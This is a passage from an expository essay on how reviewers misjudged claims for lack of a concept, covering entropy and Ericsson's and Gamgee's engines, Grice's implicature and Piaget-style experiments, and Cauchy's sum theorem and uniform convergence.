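Without such a measurement, people argued from principle. The editor of *Appletons' Mechanics' Magazine* wrote that a regenerator free of losses would let one ounce of coal a day pump the Niagara River dry. The Institution of Civil Engineers in London devoted at least three meetings to the subject in 1853. There, the aviation pioneer Sir George Cayley compared escaping heat to friction. He said that a billiard ball would roll forever on a perfectly smooth surface, and that an engine that lost no heat would need almost no fuel.

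The opponents were right that Ericsson's engine could not do this, but many of them had poor reasons. In Scientific American's *Caloric—Perpetual Motion* (1853), a reader correctly pointed out that the warm water leaving a steam engine can still make cold air expand, so leftover heat can do further work, but he also wrongly thought that the engine had used up none of its heat. Ericsson's supporters said that air heated by 480 degrees Fahrenheit lost only 30 degrees on each stroke. The editors calculated that, if this were true, the piston could travel 52 feet at full pressure after the fire was cut off. They thought it could travel only 12 feet at half that pressure, so they called the claim a deception.

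But they got the 12 feet by assuming that a single charge of air had to do all the work, with no regenerator. This assumed the point in dispute. They also treated degrees of temperature as quantities of heat.

Three weeks later the editors did better in Scientific American's *Scientific Apologists for the Caloric Engine* (1853), which correctly distinguishes saving heat that has not yet done any work from gaining power by passing heat back and forth, and calls these "totally different doctrines". But it also insists that an ounce of coal can raise 50 tons of water one foot "and no more", whatever the device. At the heating value that Ericsson used for coal, this is only about a fifth of the energy in the ounce, and modern power stations get considerably more work from it.

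Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the Institution's vice president, thought the regenerator was a mystification and treated it like any other scheme for perpetual motion. He complained that it was "extremely difficult to disprove that which did not exist at all". Another member, Hawksley, said that the regenerator had no mechanical effect and that the coal did everything. Their suspicion kept them from accepting Ericsson's claim, but it gave them no way to separate that claim from the device's real use in saving fuel. Their colleague William Siemens soon applied the same principle to industrial furnaces with great success. A reviewer who had concluded from Ericsson's ship that regenerators were worthless would have rejected those furnaces.

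In 1853 Michael Faraday still doubted the advantages of the regenerator. About twenty years earlier, he had begun a public lecture on an earlier Ericsson engine by saying that he had just realised his explanation was wrong and that he did not know why the engine worked.

Benjamin Cheverton came closest to the idea of entropy. He told the Institution that doing work changed the "intensity" of heat but not its quantity, and apologised for his "want of an adequate terminology". He was wrong about the quantity, but he had seen that heat can become less useful without disappearing, which Cayley's billiard ball leaves out.

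One of Ericsson's claims could be refuted without any new concept. In the 1840s James Joule, a Manchester brewer and physicist, had measured how much heat a given amount of work produces. One horsepower for an hour is equivalent to 2,545 British thermal units of heat. Ericsson said that the expanding air used up only two ounces of coal per horsepower each hour, which by his own figure for coal comes to 1,375 units. So he was claiming nearly twice as much work as the heat could supply. Major John Barnard, an army engineer, knew Joule's result and applied it to the regenerator, but he made mistakes in his long calculations. Ericsson dismissed them as "symbolical mystification".

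Ericsson could have accepted Joule's result, granted that an engine turns 5% of its heat into work, and still said that he would recover the other 95%. Ferguson notes that there was no clear explanation in 1853 of why he could not.

### Thomson's puzzle and Clausius's answer

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had run into the underlying problem a few years earlier. Carnot's theory required all the heat that enters an engine to leave it again, but if Joule was right, some of it had to become work. In 1848 Thomson sided with Carnot and called the conversion of heat into work "probably impossible, certainly undiscovered", since Joule had only shown work turning into heat.

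Thomson put the difficulty more sharply in *An Account of Carnot's Theory of the Motive Power of Heat* (1849). When heat passes through a metal bar from a hot body to a cold one, it produces no work, though an engine in the bar's place could have produced some. Thomson agreed with Joule that nature destroys no energy, so he asked what had become of that work. He could not simply give up Carnot's theory, though, because it made correct predictions. Water swells as it freezes, so it can lift a weight. If pressure did not change its freezing point, an engine could get work from ice with no fall in temperature, which the theory forbids. Thomson's brother James therefore predicted in 1849 that pressure lowers the freezing point, by about 0.0075°C per atmosphere. William Thomson measured the effect the next year and found close to the predicted amount.

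When two well-supported principles conflict, as these did, it may mean a concept is missing. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius resolved the conflict in 1850 by keeping Carnot's limit on engines and giving up the belief that engines consume no heat. Some of the heat turns into work, as Joule said, and the rest passes from the hot body to the cold one. Thomson reached the same position in 1851.

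Carnot's proof now needed a new basis. Take a reversible engine that draws 1,000 joules (J) of heat from a body at 500 K (kelvins, or degrees Celsius above absolute zero), turns 400 J into work and passes 600 J to a body at 300 K. Suppose a rival engine could turn half its heat into work, taking 800 J from the hot body, doing 400 J of work and passing 400 J to the cold body. That work could drive the reversible engine backwards, so that it takes 600 J from the cold body and delivers 1,000 J to the hot one. Together the two engines would create no energy, which is consistent with Joule's principle, but they would move 200 J from the cold body to the hot one and change nothing else. Clausius ruled this out by taking it as a law of nature that heat does not pass from cold to hot by itself.

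Clausius turned the rule into a quantity in 1854, and in 1865 he named it entropy, from a Greek word for transformation. When a body at a steady absolute temperature T takes in heat Q, its entropy rises by Q/T, and when it gives off that heat, its entropy falls by the same amount. The total entropy of everything involved cannot fall.

Entropy gives the limit on an engine's work directly. A body at 500 K that gives up 1,000 J of heat loses 1,000/500 = 2 J/K of entropy. The cold body, at 300 K, has to gain at least that much entropy, which takes at least 2 × 300 = 600 J of heat. That leaves at most 400 J, or 40%, for work. For any two temperatures, the largest fraction of the heat that can become work is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot).

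| What happens to 1,000 J from a body at 500 K | Work | Heat reaching the body at 300 K | Change in total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best possible engine uses it | 400 J | 600 J | 0 |
| It flows straight through a metal bar | 0 J | 1,000 J | +1.33 J/K |
| An engine turns all of it into work | 1,000 J | 0 J | −2 J/K (impossible) |

In the case of the metal bar, the answer to Thomson's question is that no energy has disappeared, but 400 J of it can no longer be turned into work. The rise in entropy measures this loss, since 1.33 J/K multiplied by 300 K is 400 J.

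Without a regenerator, the fire has to supply all the heat that warms each charge of cold air, and the spent air carries its heat away. A perfect regenerator would warm the cold air with heat from the spent air, letting a suitable engine reach the calculated 40% limit. It could not exceed that limit, because the remaining 600 J leave at 300 K, too cool to heat air already at that temperature. For the *Ericsson*, Ferguson puts the limit at about one third of the heat.

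Several engineers in the dispute understood that a regenerator could save heat that would otherwise be wasted, but not heat that had already done work. Siemens tried to estimate the saving and concluded that a perfect caloric engine would need a fourteenth of the fuel of a Watt steam engine. None of the disputants whom Ferguson quotes said that the two temperatures limited the engine's efficiency, although Clausius and Thomson had already published the reasoning. F. A. P. Barnard, a professor in Alabama, saw part of the problem at the time. He wrote that the theory of heat had recently changed, and that people who argued from what they had learned twenty years earlier were liable to make serious errors.

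The Scottish engineer William Rankine, whom Daub discusses, analysed air engines with the new theory in 1854. He included the analysis in his 1859 manual of the steam engine, where any engineer could read it. In 1855 Ericsson still expected that a mass of wire the size of a haystack would one day yield more power than a mountain of coal.

### Gamgee's ammonia engine

Around 1880 John Gamgee, a British veterinarian who had taken up refrigeration, proposed an engine, the Zeromotor, that would need no fuel. Liquid ammonia boils at −33°C at atmospheric pressure, so ordinary river water is warm enough to turn it into vapour at high pressure. The vapour would drive a piston and cool as it expanded. Gamgee believed this cooling would turn nearly all the vapour back into liquid, which a pump would return to the boiler.

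Benjamin Franklin Isherwood, a senior US Navy engineer, read Gamgee's explanation and recommended the engine to the Navy Department. Invention & Technology's *The Perpetual Search For Perpetual Motion* quotes his view that it served the "immensely more important purpose of generating power itself". The magazine dates the recommendation to 1882, but 1881 seems more likely, because Gamgee received a US patent in April 1881 and President James Garfield, who also inspected the motor according to Hibbert's *The second law violators*, died that September. Hibbert adds that it was unclear at the time where the United States would find enough coal for its growing fleet, so the Navy had a strong reason to hope that Gamgee was right.

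The engine was supposed to turn heat from the water around the ship into work, so a reviewer who checked only that the energy balanced would have found nothing wrong. But the engine would have reduced total entropy, which is impossible. Suppose it draws 1,000 J from surroundings at 293 K (20°C), turns all of it into work and returns the ammonia to its original state. The surroundings lose 1,000/293, or about 3.4 J/K, of entropy, and nothing else gains any.

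The engine would fail at the step where the vapour has to turn back into liquid. Even in an ideal expansion from 20°C down to atmospheric pressure, only about an eighth of the ammonia would condense. The rest could condense at that pressure only by giving its heat to something colder than −33°C, and a ship in warm water has nothing that cold. A refrigerator could supply the cold, but running it would take at least as much work as the engine produced.

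By 1881 Clausius's law was about thirty years old, and a physicist could have found the fault at once. Henry Rowland, one of the leading American experts on heat, taught in Baltimore, some forty miles from the Navy Department. Isherwood only had to ask, like the road reviewer with an actuary down the corridor. His training helps explain why he may not have thought to. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Benjamin Franklin Isherwood* (1941) says that the young Navy engineer corps had no technical schools to recruit from, so its engineers learned both the trade and its theory in engine builders' shops. But Rankine's manual had been available for more than twenty years, and Isherwood was an experienced researcher who had published long studies of steam engines, so he may have known the law and failed to see that it applied.

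Some engineers knew the law and rejected it. Jacob Wainwright, an American civil engineer, complained that thermodynamics rested on "faith and a bald supposition". It did rest on an assumption nobody could prove, that perpetual motion is impossible. But in their work on ice, the Thomson brothers had already used this assumption to predict a measurement before anyone made it.

The US Patent Office found a way to judge such machines without settling this argument. From 1891 it required a model with every application for a perpetual-motion machine, and an examiner needs no theory of heat to see whether a model runs. A demonstration can still mislead, as Ericsson's test engine did when it ran for an hour without a fire. In the 1870s John Keely raised five million dollars for research into an "etheric force", but his machine turned out to run on hidden compressed air.

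## Claims about word meaning, judged without the idea of implicature

Philosophers who study what words mean have no figures to check their claims against, such as the death rates the Vienna doctors could compare or the weight of Ericsson's coal. In the 1940s and 1950s many of them, especially at Oxford, tried to settle old problems by studying how people ordinarily talk. They often noticed that a remark would sound odd in some situation and concluded that it would not be true there. In the 1960s the Oxford philosopher Paul Grice explained what was wrong with many of these arguments. A true remark can sound odd because making it would suggest something else that is false or out of place. Grice called what a speaker suggests in this way, rather than says, an implicature.

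### From "odd to say" to "not true"

Gilbert Ryle (1953) observed that philosophers since Plato have argued from what people can and cannot say. He had used such an argument himself in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he noted that people ordinarily discuss whether an action was voluntary only when somebody seems to be at fault. They might ask whether someone broke a window voluntarily, but not whether a tenant voluntarily paid the rent on time. Philosophers had extended the word to good actions too, and Ryle thought this partly caused the problem of free will. If he was right, a philosopher who asks whether the tenant paid voluntarily is misusing the word.

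Norman Malcolm raised a similar objection to G. E. Moore's answer to sceptics about the external world. Moore had held up a hand and claimed to know that it was a hand. Malcolm argued that people say "I know" when there is doubt to settle, and that nobody in the room doubted that Moore had a hand. He concluded that Moore had misused "know".

A similar argument concerned perception. Some philosophers wanted to analyse seeing a red object partly in terms of its looking red to the viewer. Critics replied that people say "it looks red to me" only when somebody doubts or denies that the thing is red, and that otherwise the remark is neither true nor false. Such doubts and denials are rare, so the analysis would fail for nearly everything people see.

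Grice lists all three arguments, with others, in the "Prolegomena" to *Studies in the Way of Words* (1989). Each begins with a sound observation, that people would not normally make a certain remark unless somebody was at fault or in doubt. Asking more English speakers would only have confirmed it. The philosophers explained it wrongly by assuming that the words themselves required the fault or the doubt. Their approach encouraged that assumption. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Language Philosophy*, they studied the use of expressions, not expressions in themselves. Anyone who equates a word's meaning with its use will naturally treat any restriction on its use as part of its meaning.

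### The pillar box

Grice wanted to defend the analysis of perception that the "looks red" argument threatened. In *The Causal Theory of Perception* (1961) he admits he had long found the dispute almost impossible to settle. A defender could say that the fact reported by "it looks red to me" holds whether or not anyone has doubts. A critic would reply that this assumes the fact can be separated from the doubt, which was what they disagreed about. Grice came to suspect that neither side had proofs, "but only inducements" to see the matter one way or the other.

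He then found an argument that the critics were wrong to call "It looks red to me" neither true nor false when nobody doubts the colour. Suppose he has Smith's Disease, an invented illness whose attacks make red things look some other colour. During an attack he stands with a friend in front of an ordinary British pillar box, which both of them know is red, and says that it looks red to him. The remark baffles the friend, who has not heard of the illness. Once he learns about the attack, the friend will say that the remark was false. So the remark can be false even when nobody doubts the colour.

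A critic could still say that the remark is true only if there is doubt. Grice replied that a person can say, in effect, "my palm looks pink to me, though I don't mean to suggest that anyone might doubt it is pink". This is wordy and boring, but it makes sense, which it would not if the first half already stated that there was doubt.

Grice also suggested that the critics had blamed the word "looks" for an oddness that came from the situation they imagined. In it, two people look at the same pillar box in good light, and "this looks red to me" is baffling because it tells the hearer nothing new. But "this is red" would be at least as baffling there, and nobody concludes that it is neither true nor false.

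The same paper contains a short proof that a misleading remark can be true. A man who knows that his wife is in the kitchen tells a caller that she is in the kitchen or the bedroom. The caller will assume that he doesn't know which. Suppose those are the only two rooms in the house. Since she is in the house, she must be in one of them, so what he said is true. Grice's explanation for the caller's assumption was that people expect a speaker to have a good reason for making a weaker statement than he could.

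### How "some" comes to suggest "not all"

Grice developed this into a general theory in lectures at Harvard in 1967. They circulated in manuscript, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes, and part of them appeared in print as *Logic and Conversation* (1975). The theory starts from the cooperative principle: speakers normally contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice divided this into four groups of maxims:

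- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

He did not think these rules applied only to language. For example, someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

An implicature is something a hearer must assume the speaker believes in order to see a remark as cooperative. If a stranded driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver will assume the garage may be open, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant.

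The best-known case is the step from "some" to "not all". Suppose someone says that some athletes smoke. A hearer can reason as follows:

1. "All athletes smoke" would have been more informative, just as relevant and no longer.
2. A cooperative speaker who was in a position to say it would have done so.
3. So this speaker either believes it is false or does not know whether it is true.
4. The speaker probably does know.
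5. So the speaker believes that not all athletes smoke.
6. The speaker can expect the hearer to work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, and so has implicated it.

Throughout, "some" means only "at least one". If the hearer has no reason to accept step 4, the reasoning stops at step 3, and the speaker may have implied only that he does not know.

Ryle's observation has a similar explanation. Saying that a tenant paid her rent voluntarily adds a detail that normally matters only when something about the action is in question. A hearer will wonder what was wrong with the payment, but the tenant may still have paid it voluntarily.

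### Three tests, and Sadock's objections

Grice held that several features distinguish implicatures from word meanings. Three of these features can serve as tests, and "that looks red to me" passes all three.

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself, as in "that appears red, and it is red", an example from a University of Washington teaching handout. The situation can also cancel it. A patient who tells an eye specialist that a card looks red does not suggest that it might be some other colour.

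The implicature also survives rewording, because it depends on what the speaker says and not on the choice of words. "It seems red to me" suggests the same doubt as "it looks red to me". However, "she was poor but honest" suggests a contrast that disappears when "and" replaces "but", so the contrast comes from the word "but".

Finally, a hearer can work out the implicature. A person who can see that a box is red would usually just say so. If he says only that it looks red, he probably has a reason for holding back, most often doubt.

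Jerrold Sadock argued in *On Testing for Conversational Implicature* (1978) that Grice's tests do not settle whether something is an implicature. Bottyán reviews his objections in *The operationality of Grice's tests for implicature*. The maxims are so vague that a hearer can use them to work out almost anything. The rewording test fails where a language has no exact synonym. It also picks out things that are not implicatures by Grice's account. For example, "he has left off beating his wife" and "he doesn't beat his wife any more" both convey that he used to beat her, but Grice did not count this as an implicature. Bottyán adds that the test is circular, since choosing a synonym requires already knowing which part of the message is literal meaning.

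Sadock thought cancellation was the best test for implicature, but it cannot distinguish an implicature from an ambiguity. "Everyone speaks only one language" may mean that each person speaks a single language, or that they all speak the same one. A speaker can add "although no one language is spoken by everyone" without contradiction. The addition might cancel an implicature, or it might show which of two literal meanings the speaker meant. Grice preferred not to assume extra meanings without need, but this rule for choosing between theories does not show which is true.

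An implicature may not even need to be cancellable. If someone asks whether Tom is 65 or blind, a speaker who answers "Tom is 65" implies that the answer is yes. He cannot then deny this, because it follows logically from what he said. Zakkou (2025) argues that some cases of this kind may rightly be classed as implicatures. Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, calls the tests for implicature useful but concludes that none is fail-safe. Grice himself doubted that the tests could be decisive even when combined.

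Sadock's objection is less help to the philosophers whom Grice criticised. If "looks" is ambiguous and one of its meanings includes doubt, the theorist of perception can use the other. Similarly, if "voluntary" has a broader meaning that covers blameless actions, philosophers who call those actions voluntary are not misusing the word. To keep their conclusions, Ryle needed every literal meaning of "voluntary" to include fault, and the critics of "looks red" needed every literal meaning of "looks" to include doubt. Cancellation is good evidence against both claims.

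### Davis's objections to the derivation

Wayne Davis went further in a 1998 book, arguing that Grice's principles do not explain implicatures at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, which Davis also wrote, sets out the dispute. One problem is that "several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke" are, like "all athletes smoke", more informative than "some athletes smoke". The steps that derive "not all" from "some" would therefore also show that a speaker who says "some" is denying that several do, which people hardly ever mean. The derivation seems to work for "all" because everybody already knows which implicature it should produce.

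A related problem is that cooperation rarely requires the speaker to hold one particular belief. Someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" may mean that he left a few, that he lost count or, as a joke, that he ate them all. Davis also points out that people imply things when they are not cooperating. A defendant asked whether he was at the bank on the day of the robbery may answer that he took his mother to the hospital, hoping to mislead the court. Davis proposes instead that implying "not all" by saying "some" is largely a custom that speakers learn from one another.

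Grice's defenders have offered several repairs. Jennifer Saul and Mitchell Green treated the theory as an account of what a speaker can properly imply, whatever he has in mind. Davis replied that all three readings of the cookie remark are proper, so none is required. Kasmirli, in *Conversational implicature*, tried a similar repair but found that it could not supply norms that hold independently of the speaker. Patrick Rysiew proposed that the implied belief need only be likely, not required. Davis answered that the evidence often does not make it more likely than its rivals. Michael Blome-Tillmann suggested using Grice's reasoning only to test for implicatures, not to predict them, but the test is not much use because it also approves false cases.

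The objection about "several" is hard to answer, and Grice's maxims alone do not answer it. But it concerns how implicatures arise, not whether they differ from literal meaning. Davis agrees that "not all" is not part of the meaning of "some". So even if he is right about the rest, the arguments about "voluntary" and "looks red" still contain the mistake Grice found in them.

### Experiments that marked sensible answers wrong

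Psychologists made a similar mistake when they scored people's answers without considering what the question suggested. In Jean Piaget's test of number conservation, an adult lays out two matching rows of counters, and the child agrees that they have the same number. The adult then bunches up or spreads out one row and asks again. Many young children say that one row has more. According to *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations* (Le Corre and Carey, 2008), Piaget took this as evidence that children have no concept of number until about the age of six.

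But an adult who deliberately changes something and then repeats a question seems to suggest that the change matters. Grice defined implicature for statements, but people imply things with questions in much the same way. A child may answer the question the adult seems to be asking, perhaps one about length.

James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson tested this in 1974 with 80 children aged four to six. In one condition, the experimenter rearranged the materials in the usual way. In the other, a "naughty teddy" messed them up, which gave the adult an innocent reason to ask again. More children answered correctly after the accident. Judith Danovitch and Nicholaus Noles's laboratories at the University of Louisville later used the same two conditions in a version published by the video journal JoVE, which reports scores of 12% correct after the deliberate change and 62% after the teddy's.

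Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant instead removed the repeated question. Their experiment, which ShortCutsTV (2011) summarises, tested 252 children aged about five to eight on mass, number and volume. Children generally did better when the adult asked only once, after the change. Older children still did better than younger ones on every task, so the wording explains only part of the difficulty.

The teddy result has a rival explanation too. A child who is busy watching the bear may miss what happens to the counters and just repeat the first answer, which is still correct. Chris Moore and Douglas Frye tested this in 1986 by including trials in which the number of counters changed. The accident helped children when the counters had only moved, but hurt their performance when the number had changed. So some children who passed with the teddy may not have understood conservation, though this doesn't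 support Piaget's reading of their failures in the standard test.

In studies of "some", marking answers by logic made adults look worse than children. In the first of three experiments in Ira Noveck's *When children are more logical than adults* (2001), people saw two open boxes, one with a parrot and a bear and the other with only a parrot. They learned that a closed box had the same contents as one of these, so it had to contain a parrot. "There might be a parrot in the box" is then true but weaker than it could be. Seven- and nine-year-olds accepted it significantly more often than adults.

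The third experiment, in French, used statements like "some giraffes have long necks". The groups were small, especially the adult group (Katsos 2017).

| Group | Number of people | Accepted the "some" statements |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-year-olds | 31 | 89% |
| Ten-year-olds | 30 | 85% |
| Adults | 15 | 41% |

If "some" means "at least one", the statements are true, and most of the adults' answers were wrong. The adults were right to object, though, if the question is whether a sensible person would make the statements. The percentages do not show whether each person was answering that question or judging whether the statements were true. In Noveck's second experiment, training on the box task made adults less likely to read "might" as ruling out "must", which showed that they could change their approach.

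Later researchers disputed what the children's answers showed. Papafragou and Musolino (2003) found that five-year-olds usually accepted "some" when "all" was true, but rejected it about half the time after training that drew their attention to odd descriptions. Katsos notes that Noveck's task is fairly hard and that Noveck avoided tying the ability to infer implicatures to a particular age. The age at which children seem to acquire this ability therefore depends partly on the test, as it did with Piaget's counters.

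### Finding the error with no outcome to measure

Ryle and Malcolm could not rely on a later result to prove them wrong, because their evidence was what speakers find odd, and speakers agreed about that. But philosophers could still have compared cases that differed in only one respect. Grice kept the pillar box and changed the sentence from "it looks red" to "it is red", which was just as odd. He also suggested keeping the sentence and changing the situation so that only the speaker can see the object, which makes "It looks red to me" an ordinary thing to say. McGarrigle and Donaldson likewise kept the question and changed who moved the counters.

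Philosophers could also have asked speakers whether a remark would be false in a given situation, not just whether anyone would make it. The two answers can differ, as they do for the man whose wife is in the kitchen. All of these tests used existing terms, and a philosopher could have carried them out at a desk in 1949. But they depended on speakers' judgments, and Sadock's example about languages shows that such judgments can be consistent with two explanations. Other work with no outcome to check, such as AI-written safety research judged by people, may face the same limit.

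There were also signs that something was wrong. The same argument kept working for words as different as "voluntary", "know" and "looks", which suggested a common cause outside their meanings. Grice also noticed that the argument about "looks" was an even quicker way to dismiss scepticism about the material world, because it would stop sceptics from stating their worry at all. In psychology, the sign was that people seemed to become less logical with age. Lecture slides from Goethe University Frankfurt list several such findings, including a 1973 study by Scott Paris in which older participants were more likely to take "or" to mean "not both".

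Part of the idea of implicature already existed. Papafragou and Musolino point out that John Stuart Mill had described the step from "some" to "not all" in 1867. Mill explained that listeners make this inference because a speaker who had seen all of someone's children would probably have said so, not because "some" means "not all". But he was discussing logic, so a philosopher puzzling over "voluntary" had no obvious reason to look there.

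## Cauchy's theorem on infinite sums, judged without uniform convergence

Mathematicians can make this kind of mistake too, although being able to check a proof line by line ought to make them safer from it than physicians or philosophers. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy, a professor at the École Polytechnique in Paris, published a short proof about infinite sums that had a gap in it. Five years later the Norwegian mathematician Niels Abel pointed out a sum that seemed to contradict the theorem. No one explained what was wrong with the proof for another two decades, because the explanation needed a distinction between two kinds of convergence.

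### The theorem and its proof

The theorem comes from Cauchy's textbook *Cours d'Analyse*, where he insisted on checking whether an infinite series has a sum before using it. Ortega Ríos writes in *Niels Abel estudia el curso de Análisis del Profesor Cauchy* that engineering students found Cauchy's courses very hard and that some colleagues saw no need for so much rigour.

A series converges if its partial sums, the totals of its first n terms, approach a fixed number as n grows, and that number is its sum. In Cauchy's definition, as translated in MacTutor's *Cauchy's Calculus*, a function is continuous if an infinitely small increase in the variable always produces an infinitely small increase in the function, so its graph has no jumps. Cauchy's theorem is that if every term of a convergent series is a continuous function of x, the sum is continuous too.

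To prove it, he split the sum s(x) into the first n terms, sₙ(x), and the remainder, rₙ(x). The argument runs as follows:

1. Move x by a tiny amount h.
2. The first part, sₙ, adds up finitely many continuous functions, so it changes only by a tiny amount.
3. Because the series converges, rₙ is tiny when n is very large, so its change is tiny too.
4. The whole sum therefore changes by a tiny amount, which makes it continuous.

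Cauchy then checked the theorem on the series 1 + x + x² + x³ + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − x) when x is between −1 and 1. This function is indeed continuous there.

### The step that fails

The mistake is in step 3, which needs the remainder to be small at two points, x and x + h. Convergence guarantees that the remainder eventually becomes small at each point, but the number of terms this takes can differ between points.

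The series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + … shows the problem for x from 0 to 1. Every term is continuous, and the first n terms add up to xⁿ. At x = 1 this partial sum is always 1, but at any smaller x it tends to 0 as n grows. The sum of the series is therefore 0 for every x below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1.

| x | Terms needed to bring xⁿ below 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 |
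| 0.9999 | 46,050 |

No single n is enough for every x below 1. After 4,603 terms, for example, xⁿ is still 0.63 at x = 0.9999.

Suppose a reader follows Cauchy's proof at x = 1 and takes 459 terms. To keep the change in sₙ below 0.01, she can move x by at most about 0.00002. But at x = 0.99998 the remainder after 459 terms is still about 0.99 in size. Getting it below 0.01 there takes about 230,000 terms, and with that many terms sₙ changes by 0.99 between the two points. She can make the change in x smaller again, but then she needs still more terms.

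The same mistake is easy to make in modern notation. nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem* gives a version in which every line looks correct because the letter n stands for two numbers of terms, one chosen at x and the other at x + h. When each number has its own letter, the last line plainly doesn't follow. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof, would have rejected that step.

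### Uniform convergence

Mathematicians now distinguish two conditions:

- Pointwise convergence: for every tolerance ε > 0 and every point x, there is a number N such that |s(x) − sₙ(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N.
- Uniform convergence: for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a number N such that |s(x) − sₙ(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N and every point x.

In pointwise convergence N may depend on x. In uniform convergence one N has to work everywhere.

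The distinction depends on whether "there is a number N" comes before or after "every point x", and even someone who knows this can easily get the order wrong. In *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017) criticise the historian Judith Grabiner for describing Cauchy's confusion with two phrases that differ only in whether ε or x comes first. Neither phrase contains a "there is", so the two are logically equivalent.

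Uniform convergence repairs Cauchy's proof. The change in the sum is no larger than three quantities added together:

|s(x + h) − s(x)| ≤ |rₙ(x + h)| + |sₙ(x + h) − sₙ(x)| + |rₙ(x)|

We first choose n so that the remainder is below ε/3 at every point, including x + h for any h we choose later. Keeping that n, we then choose h small enough to bring the middle quantity below ε/3. The remainders at x and x + h are still below ε/3, so the total is below ε.

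Between 0 and 0.99 the powers of x do converge uniformly, since 459 terms are enough at every point, and their limit is continuous there. The series Cauchy used as a check also converges uniformly on any interval that stops short of −1 and 1. Power series in general (sums of multiples of 1, x, x² and so on) do the same if the interval stays inside the range where they converge. The theorem therefore held for the series mathematicians knew best, and testing it on more of them would only have increased their confidence.

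### Abel's exceptions

Abel admired *Cours d'Analyse* and wrote in 1826 that every analyst who loved rigour should study it. In a footnote to the same paper, he remarked that Cauchy's theorem seemed to "suffer exceptions". He gave the series

sin φ − ½ sin 2φ + ⅓ sin 3φ − …

Between −π and π the series adds up to φ/2, so the sum approaches π/2 as φ approaches π. At φ = π every term is zero, so the sum drops to 0. Abel added that many other series were well known to behave this way. According to nLab, Joseph Fourier, who had used sums of sines and cosines to represent functions with jumps, already knew of some.

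Abel's paper was about the binomial series, which is a power series. He proved a continuity theorem for power series and did not use Cauchy's general theorem. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later called this way of dealing with counterexamples "exception-barring". It gave Abel correct results but did not explain why the sine series was an exception, so mathematicians could not use it to tell whether an unfamiliar series would be one too.

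A mathematician in 1826 could have worked out how many terms of Abel's series are needed at several points to get within 0.01 of the sum, and would have seen the number grow without limit as φ approached π. The calculation doesn't require the concept of uniform convergence, but mathematicians then had no obvious reason to compare the counts at different points.

### Three ways to the gap

Christoph Gudermann described uniform convergence only informally in an 1838 paper on elliptic functions and did not use it in his proofs. His student Karl Weierstrass later made it a standard tool.

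The physicist George Gabriel Stokes needed to know when he could trust the series he used in problems about heat and fluids. In his 1847 paper *On the Critical Values of the Sums of Periodic Series*, he considered a series whose terms depend on a small positive quantity h. One can add up all the terms and then let h shrink to zero, or set h to zero in each term and then add. The results can differ, and Stokes constructed an example in which the first procedure gives 3 and the second gives 1.

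He proved that the two can differ only if the convergence becomes "infinitely slow", meaning that the number of terms needed for a given accuracy increases without limit as h shrinks. The powers of x behave like this near 1, where h is the distance from 1.

Stokes also argued for the converse, that infinitely slow convergence always produces a discontinuity or an infinite value. This is false if he meant convergence that is not uniform. The partial sums nx/(1 + n²x²) approach 0 at every x, so their limit is continuous, but the nth partial sum equals ½ at x = 1/n, so the convergence is not uniform. Stokes's concept was close to the modern one but not the same. His proof shows only that, for any given accuracy, some fixed number of terms gives that accuracy everywhere close to the point, while uniform convergence also requires every larger number of terms to do so.

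In Munich, Philipp Ludwig Seidel observed in *Note über eine Eigenschaft der Reihen, welche discontinuirliche Functionen darstellen* that if Cauchy's theorem were true, series of continuous functions could not represent discontinuous ones. Fourier's series did represent discontinuous functions, so something had to be wrong. According to nLab, Seidel analysed Cauchy's argument and realised that it would work if the choice of n did not depend on h.

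Cauchy returned to the subject in 1853. He now required that the sum of the terms from the nth to any later term "always" become infinitely small when n is infinitely large. To show that this excluded series like Abel's, he set x = 1/n in the closely related series sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …. The remainder after n terms is then about 0.62, however large n is, so the series does not meet the condition.

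It is unclear whether Cauchy thought he was correcting a mistake. Lit2Go's *History of Modern Mathematics* says that he acknowledged Abel's criticism, while nLab calls the 1853 paper his most thorough defence of the theorem. Bascelli and colleagues report that historians have long debated whether he changed the condition or only made it clearer.

### Lakatos's method

In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), Lakatos used the history of this theorem to explain how mathematicians can get a new concept from a counterexample. They start with a conjecture, here that a convergent sum of continuous functions is continuous, and find a rough proof that breaks it into smaller claims, or lemmas. When somebody later finds a counterexample to the conjecture, they search the proof for the lemma it also violates, which Lakatos called the guilty lemma. They then make that lemma a condition of the theorem, and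 this condition is the new concept.

The false lemma in a proof may be one that nobody had stated. The philosopher Gregory Currie explains that a counterexample may satisfy all the stated premises, in which case they do not establish the conclusion and the proof must rely on a hidden one. Abel's series was such a counterexample. Its terms are continuous and it converges at every point, so it meets both conditions of the 1821 theorem as most readers understood them. The hidden premise was that the same number of terms would approximate the sum to a given accuracy at all nearby points.

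A reviewer can therefore look for a fault before anyone has a name for it. She can work through the proof one step at a time, putting in actual numbers from the counterexample, until a step fails, as the reader did at x = 1 with 459 terms. This requires a counterexample that people accept and a proof with steps to check. The Vienna obstetricians had no such proof, and neither did the philosophers who argued about "voluntary".

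The method also leaves some choice about which concept to form. Ortega Ríos finds two places where Cauchy's argument breaks down, the choice of n and the choice of h. Uniform convergence fixes the first, which is enough to make the theorem true. Mathematicians later found that they could instead fix the second and make the theorem true by requiring equicontinuity, which means that a single h is small enough for all the partial sums at once.

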